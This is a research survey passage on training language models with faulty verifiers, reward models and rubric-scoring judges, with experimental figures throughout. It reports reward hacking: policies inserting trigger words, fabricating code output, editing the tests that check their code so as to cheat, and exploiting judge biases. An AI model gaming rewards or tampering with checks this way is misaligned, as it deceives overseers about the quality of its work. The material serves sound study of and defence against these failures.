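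The real grader may do worse than this, because it learned from the experts' choices and probably shares some of their mistakes. Those shared mistakes raise its agreement with the experts without making it more accurate. Mistakes that most experts make also matter more for training than random ones. If experts disagree at random, the reward is noisy, which Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests would mainly slow training. If most experts slightly overrate long answers, the policy can learn to write long answers. When two experts disagree because they want different things, there may be no better answer for q to refer to.

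### Verifier's law in late 2026

On a strict reading of verifier's law, AI should be improving quickly on checkable tasks and slowly on everything else. It is plainly improving quickly on checkable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 2026, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, it doubled every four months on METR's original tasks. METR's report adds far longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

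METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A yes-or-no measure of whether the designs were useful would have missed this progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it is hard to say how much slower the progress is.

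OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concerns the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI says its models do worse on the real tasks employees give them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America.

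Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. By his calculation, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmark design, because a program has to score the tasks and benchmarks therefore favour clearly defined tasks over the messier ones that make up real work.

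Benchmarks differ from ordinary work in more than checkability, however. A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, while a real request may depend on a conversation that the agent never saw, or may be impossible. OpenAI's success rates also varied widely between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Wei's law does not readily explain this gap, because a program can test whether such code gives the right output and how fast it runs, while deciding whether a monitor raised the right concerns takes more judgement. The most likely explanation is that monitoring is easier. Wei's law compares how readily developers can train AI to do different tasks, and OpenAI's figures do not separate this from how hard the tasks are to begin with.

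Developers' effort is another rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these subjects are easy to verify, but AI companies had also explicitly targeted them, so we cannot tell from the acceleration whether verifiability or effort mattered more. Another measure, WeirdML V2, tests whether models can write machine-learning code without external tools. A program can score this too, yet Epoch AI found no similar acceleration, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of task. The analysis had only about a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed a change. Effort and verifiability are also hard to separate in principle, because developers put their effort where they expect training to work.

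A supply of examples can make up for a missing verifier. Language models could translate between languages and write fluent letters, including letters of condolence that no program can score, before anyone trained them with verifiable rewards, because they had vast amounts of human writing to imitate. The strategic and context-dependent tasks that Karpathy lists as lagging have fewer examples to imitate. A manager's reasons for dropping a project, for instance, often go unrecorded, so the lag could come from missing data as much as from the lack of a verifier.

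A model can also fail at a task that a program can already check. Even a small error rate can make it unreliable in repeated use. For example, a model that answers 97% of easy questions about pictures correctly would have only about an 86% chance of getting five in a row right, if its errors are independent. If the model errs because it misreads the picture, a better verifier would not help, but more training on visual questions might.

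## Training experiments with faulty verifiers and learned reward models

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a missing verifier, which studies of ordinary work cannot separate from the effects of difficulty, effort and missing data. Researchers keep the model and task fixed and change only the reward. They usually choose a task with a trustworthy measure of success, called the gold reward, but train the policy on a less reliable reward instead, such as a reward model, a crude checker, or an accurate checker with errors added deliberately. If the training reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the training reward.

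The design works because researchers can use a verifier both to supply the reward for training and to find errors in a different reward. Developers who train a model to write legal memos have no verifier for either purpose.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) could follow the policy's accuracy throughout training on mathematics. When they moved to open-ended questions, their most accurate reward model was already supplying the reward, so they could not also use it to evaluate a policy that might have learned to exploit it. Instead, they had GPT-4o and human evaluators compare answers to 200 questions after training had finished.

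### Frozen reward models in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the scores of nine Atari games as the gold reward. The policy never received the score, and the experimenters blacked it out on the screen. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, which allowed many more experiments and ruled out human mistakes as a cause of failure.

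The annotator normally kept labelling clips while the policy trained, making up to 6,800 comparisons. Starting from an expert player's demonstrations, the method did better than imitation alone in most of the games and beat human players in two.

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their best runs and trained new policies against them from scratch, an experiment that Leike and colleagues used as an example of reward gaming. The new policies did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although they had the benefit of all the annotator's feedback from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically as the game score fell. A likely reason is that the new policies reached situations that had been rare in the original training, where nobody had corrected the reward model.

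Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labelling continued, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. But this annotator was a program with access to the game score, so it could identify every exploit in the clips it labelled. Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in three games and better in only one. They tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped some policies in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised dying, which the game score does not. The human labels and the game score therefore reward different goals in that game, and it is not obvious that the game score is the better measure.

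### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each one. They could compute the gold score of any answer at any point.

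They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the resulting outputs and those of the original policy. The gold score R, counted from a starting value of 0, closely followed these formulas:

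best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted both to their data. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty in RLHF.

For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

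| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among ten because the larger pool contains more answers that the reward model badly overrates. Reinforcement learning covers more distance before its gold score starts to fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, that score peaks at about 1.8 when KL is about 20 and returns to 0 when KL is about 148.

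Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the reward model about as much. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, but they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

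Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. A policy trained with the penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty therefore did no more than stopping early would have done, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. To stop at the right moment, a developer has to know when the gold score peaks, and can only learn this by measuring it.

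The fall in the gold score also says something about the kind of error involved. Suppose the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around 0. The expected gold score of an answer would then be

(reward model's score) × (variance of gold score) ÷ (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, so the gold score should still rise with the reward model's score. But the measured gold score eventually fell, so simple noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

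Because the gold reward is itself a model, the curves show only how a policy exploits the differences between a small reward model and a large one. If both models overrate confident answers, the experiment counts the extra confidence as real quality.

Later work found the same rise and fall with *direct alignment* methods, which skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding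 an explicit law for its effect. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models, or adjusting their scores pessimistically, can reduce the damage.

### Random errors

Mathematics problems with answer keys allow more precise experiments, because the experimenter can choose exactly which errors the verifier makes. Lv and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model on 57,000 problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions.

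These results broadly agree with the analysis by Rad and colleagues, in which learning depends on the sign of J, the probability that a right answer is rewarded minus the probability that a wrong answer is rewarded. J is 0.2 when 40% of the rewards are reversed and 0 when half are. But J alone does not determine the outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. Llama had also learned less than Qwen from correct rewards.

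Two verifiers with the same J can also harm training by different amounts. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues with a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more damaging, in experiments where models that interpret images and text supplied the reward for agents in simulated environments.

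It is less clear whether errors do more harm when they affect whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues argued that reversing the rewards for single answers would only slow training. But in coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Plesner and colleagues found that errors in single answers did more harm. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

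Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers were still worth rewarding because they contained useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave the policy a reward of 0.025 for each use of a phrase such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21%, then declined because the policy began re-solving problems from different viewpoints until it ran out of space for a final answer. A penalty on repetition did not prevent this, because the policy varied its wording.

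They also trained policies on open-ended questions with reward models that picked the better of two answers 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. The 65% model gave clearly worse results. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by only 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), which could easily be chance with 200 comparisons. The runs lasted only 200 steps, which may be too short for a policy to find the reward models' worst errors.

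### Errors that the policy can trigger

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, regardless of what the policy wrote, so the policy could not learn to trigger the errors. Egashira and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the policy's output, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answers, so they could add any error to the verifier and still measure true accuracy at every step.

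A small Qwen model started at about 21% and reached 85.6% when trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model ended at 0.6%. The "python" verifier did far more harm than the random one, even though it made few mistakes at the start. The model learned to write lines of Python, which it could not run, and make up the output.

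The word "Certainly" was much less harmful as a trigger. The policy learned to open with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. After seeing this difference, Egashira and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on the trigger's conditional advantage, meaning whether answers that contain it tend to be better or worse than answers without it. About 50 further runs with three-word phrases supported this explanation. A larger model from another family, OLMo3-32B, also collapsed with "python" and levelled off with "Certainly".

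A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. When one verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, the model's accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed the range so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to lower accuracy, especially for the OLMo model, probably because it pushed the policy towards consistent over- or underestimates.

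Some flaws did no harm because the policy did not find them or could earn more reward without them. One instruction-trained model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned normally. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policies ignored it because correct answers earned more reward. False negatives were also mostly harmless, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

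### Checkers and graders without added errors

Researchers have also trained policies against ordinary verifiers to look for existing errors. Huang and colleagues, whose audit found that rule-based checkers reject many correct answers, compared such a checker with a language model trained to grade answers against the key. The trained grader was more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worked less well as a reward. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose and its true accuracy did not keep pace. The policy trained with the rule-based checker did not exploit it, but was less accurate than it could have been. Another kind of trained grader, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was not exploited either.

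Process reward models are learned models that score each step of a solution, so they seem to provide a check on the reasoning that an answer key lacks. When Agrawal and colleagues used one as the reward, accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model when the researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of the gain had come from wording. A policy also learned to exploit a process reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks before training.

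Policies do not always learn to exploit a verifier's flaws, even when those flaws let wrong answers through. In the study of leaky tests for short Python programs, the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The policy kept making mistakes that the tests missed, but the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

In 2018 Leike and colleagues considered reward tampering a somewhat contrived danger for the systems of the time. It has since occurred in experiments that let the model being trained edit the program that tests its code. In Wu and Tang's experiment, one small model tried to cheat early on, failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded in cheating. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight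 models learned to cheat when they started without examples. Six models first imitated solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

One result raised doubts about how to interpret all the experiments on Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded answers at random, with the equivalent of a coin toss. A coin toss has a J of 0 and contains no information about which answers are right, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

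Random rewards did not help the Llama and OLMo2 models in the study, and made some of them worse. The benefit to Qwen also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. On that test, rewards that did not use the correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python while solving problems, although it couldn't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of training's effect on these models is to make them write code more often.

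More frequent use of code seems to explain only part of the gain. At the model's original accuracy rates of 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, using code in 65% of answers gives an overall accuracy of 49.4%, which was the starting score. Raising the share to 90% gives 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, accuracy would be 60.9%, well below the 70.8% that the model reached with random rewards. The model must also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

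Researchers have proposed three explanations for how random rewards could have this effect. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each change to the policy. The cap is proportional to a token's current probability, so with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one round, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the cap lets likely tokens gain more, so training may strengthen habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of writing code.

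Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this account. In their runs clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison does not settle the question, because the larger part averages out over many random rewards and a small bias may not. Their direct test is more persuasive, because random rewards often still improved the model without clipping, and its accuracy sometimes fell with clipping.

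The second explanation is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers, which would account for the small gains on AIME 2025.

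Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, the strength of the model. They found gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen-Math family. One was a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its training broke down. They reason that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards go to few of them. But by their own formula, random rewards on average cancel the entire advantage of correct answers, regardless of the model's strength. Their reasoning can explain why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but not why those models improve. Chen and colleagues also note that both models behind this version of Llama show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

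*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. It compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after a stage with more specialised data had begun. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so any difference had to come from the models. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Mao and colleagues conclude that training with random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use reliably.

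Their averages obscure large differences between runs. In the group of 16 runs with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for 66.5 of the group's roughly 72 points of total gain, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. A developer who wanted to keep the best run would need a verifier to find it, and choosing it that way would reintroduce the information about correctness that random rewards leave out of training.

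Part of the original gain may also be due to measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, understate how well the models did before training. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a better estimate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score is 64.3%, not 49.4%. If the final scores are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. Shao and colleagues also found that the starting score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

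The three explanations are compatible, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward was any good. The result with 40% reversed rewards has this weakness, since it also used a Qwen model and MATH-500. However, the same model failed at 50%, which makes the result somewhat more credible because it shows that the direction of the reward mattered in that experiment. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every such study include a comparison run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and problems newer than the models.

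### Remedies tested during training

The simplest remedy is occasional access to a better verifier. Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier at some steps and the faulty one at the rest. Using the correct one at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" verifier, preventing collapse required the correct one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so all further learning came from the correct one.

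When the main problem is false negatives, rechecking rejected answers helps. Xu and colleagues had a small language model review only the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. However, a more accurate verifier does not always improve results proportionately. One trained checker classified answers far better than a common rule-based one, but using it as a reward added only 0.8 points.

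If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the training updates to compensate. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the adjustment raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it on errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

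Most successful remedies for those errors close one particular loophole. In the logic puzzles where models listed classifications instead of finding the rule, a redesigned checker kept the training reward in line with the true reward. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the collapse caused by their process reward model by using it only when every answer in a group had failed the ordinary check. This also let the policy learn from groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

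Wu and Tang instead examined the policy network's internal activity. They found a pattern that accompanied cheating, and they reduced the advantage of attempts in which it was strong. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. None of the defences handled every kind of error. The wider evidence relies heavily on Qwen models and mathematics and includes few models with more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run. For agents, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers but no training studies.

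These experiments need a gold reward, which further limits the evidence to tasks that a program can score or where a second model stands in for people. Nobody can measure in the same way how far a model can be optimized against a reward model for legal memos before the memos get worse. Developers would probably notice a collapse like the one with "python" by reading a few outputs. A plateau like the one with "Certainly" would be much harder to notice, because the answers look reasonable and the reward is close to its maximum, even though more than a third of the answers are wrong.

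## Training without a verifier: rubrics, model judges and transfer

Training a model to write legal memos or give medical advice requires a reward, but no automatic verifier can supply one. Developers have tried assisting human judges, giving model judges written criteria, comparing answers with examples, using checks that catch only some mistakes, and treating a model's most frequent answer as correct. Some also expect training on checkable tasks to make a model better at everything else. How well each approach works depends largely on what connects the reward to the real quality of the answer.

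### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues expected that people would be unable to judge some results unaided, because the results would be too technical, too complex or too slow to show their effects. They proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train an assistant on a task that people can judge. The assistant then helps people judge a policy on a harder task, for example by summarising data or solving part of the problem. Once trained, that policy can help people judge the next one.

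Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. A person would have to read the whole book to give a single reward, and training may need many thousands of rewards. Helper models could summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, so developers could train the helpers by ordinary reward modelling. The person would then judge the novel using the helpers' reports.

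Leike and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy from logic. When a person checks a policy's proposal alone, the claim has the form

∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ is true". With a helper, people can also test claims of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". In chess, for example, White may have a move x that wins whatever reply y Black makes. For the novel, we can take x to be the book, y to be any objection to it, and φ to mean that the book survives the objection. The writer proposes x and the helper looks for the most damaging y, so the person has to judge one objection instead of all possible ones. Each further generation of helpers adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about can take this form, which Leike and colleagues consider a sign that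 the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

A helper's failure to find an objection is reassuring only if the helper would have found one that existed. The helpers must also cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the writer can earn a high reward by copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of aspects and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one generation of helpers to the next. If each generation kept 95% of the previous one's accuracy, only about 60% would remain after ten generations, although training helpers to look for one another's mistakes might slow the decline.

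*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, objects that such schemes assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Experts may still disagree about some parts, such as how well the prose flows. Dividing the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues think it is an open question how often this is true of the hardest research tasks. Someone also has to combine the verdicts, and ten helpers with the same blind spot provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Leike and colleagues presented the scheme as a research direction and did not test it.

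### Rubrics scored by a model judge

A rubric also divides the judgement into parts, but a model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). One version of the reward is

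reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

For the woman with the worn knee, a short rubric might check whether the answer explains the main risks of surgery (essential), discusses other treatments (important), mentions physiotherapy (optional), and avoids promising complete pain relief (a pitfall). An answer that meets every criterion except discussing other treatments earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. In another version, which worked best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

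Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analysed when judging several criteria separately is better than giving one overall verdict. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out when the verdicts are averaged. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4, while that of the average of K independent verdicts is at most 1/(4K). With ten criteria, the maximum falls from 0.25 to 0.025. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake on every criterion, averaging helps much less.

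Partial credit can also reward failure. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user wants exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 0.67, although the user may have no use for it. Dash and colleagues tested their method on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They trained on a model judge's verdicts and used the program only to measure success. Accuracy rose by up to 11.1 percentage points, so rewards of this kind can produce real improvement.

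Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for medicine and science, where no program could check most of the answers. Compared with a judge that gave marks out of ten without a rubric, the rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result is less convincing because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and graded the final answers. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would also have scored better on the test. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller.

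The reference answers mattered about as much as the rubrics. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training on marks from a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer led to a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had only a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it had only a rubric written without one. Rubrics written from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, slightly higher than the 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

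### How often model judges are wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares the verdicts of several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows each judge's mistakes as a percentage of all its verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: credited wrongly | Medicine: refused wrongly | Science: credited wrongly | Science: refused wrongly |
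|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false positive and false negative rates, but the usual false positive rate counts only unmet criteria, so it is higher. If a set of answers met 300 of 1,000 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly credit 103 of the 700 unmet criteria (15%) and fail to credit 68 of the 300 met ones (23%). Its Youden's index, J, would be about 0.63. The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests that these errors would mainly slow training if they were random.

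Other tests reported by Gupta and Joshi show how much judges vary. On the MATH-500 problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Because judges' errors overlap, a panel of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent judges.

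Judges do worse still when someone tries to fool them. Short additions with no useful content raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A policy can also find such weaknesses by itself. In one experiment with a yes-or-no judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed because the policy found an output that the judge wrongly accepted. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses prevented these collapses, but a new search found other weaknesses.

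### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Every 25 steps, they measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three stronger models.

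With the weak judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training.

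The wrong verdicts fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge credited an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. In the second, it credited a statement that the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted something on the same topic in place of the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A policy can learn to cause all three, for example by mentioning every relevant topic without saying anything precise about any of them.

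Calling three leading models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when the prompt contained only the question. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward gave no warning. A developer could stop training when the gap stops shrinking. But the measure cannot detect a bad rubric, because it only compares the policy's behaviour with and without that rubric.

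### When the rubric is wrong

This happened even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used it to train a policy on medical questions, then had the three stronger models compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

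On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may explain these changes, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Although a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, no list can cover every way an answer might be false, misleading or padded. During training, the policy met more of the content criteria and slightly fewer of the other criteria, and its answers contained more incorrect claims.

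No people compared these answers, and a judge without a rubric may undervalue completeness. The rising HealthBench score does not show whether quality improved, because 76% of that benchmark's weight also goes to things an answer should contain. The increase in incorrect claims is better evidence that quality fell. HealthBench's weighting raises the same concern about the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported on it.

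Policies exploit some of a judge's flaws but not others. After earlier work found policies using flattery, self-praise and length to gain reward, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced eight biases into judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies learned to exploit six of the eight in 68 to 478 steps, taking longer when a bias had less to do with the task. An auditing agent that did not see the judge detected all six cases.

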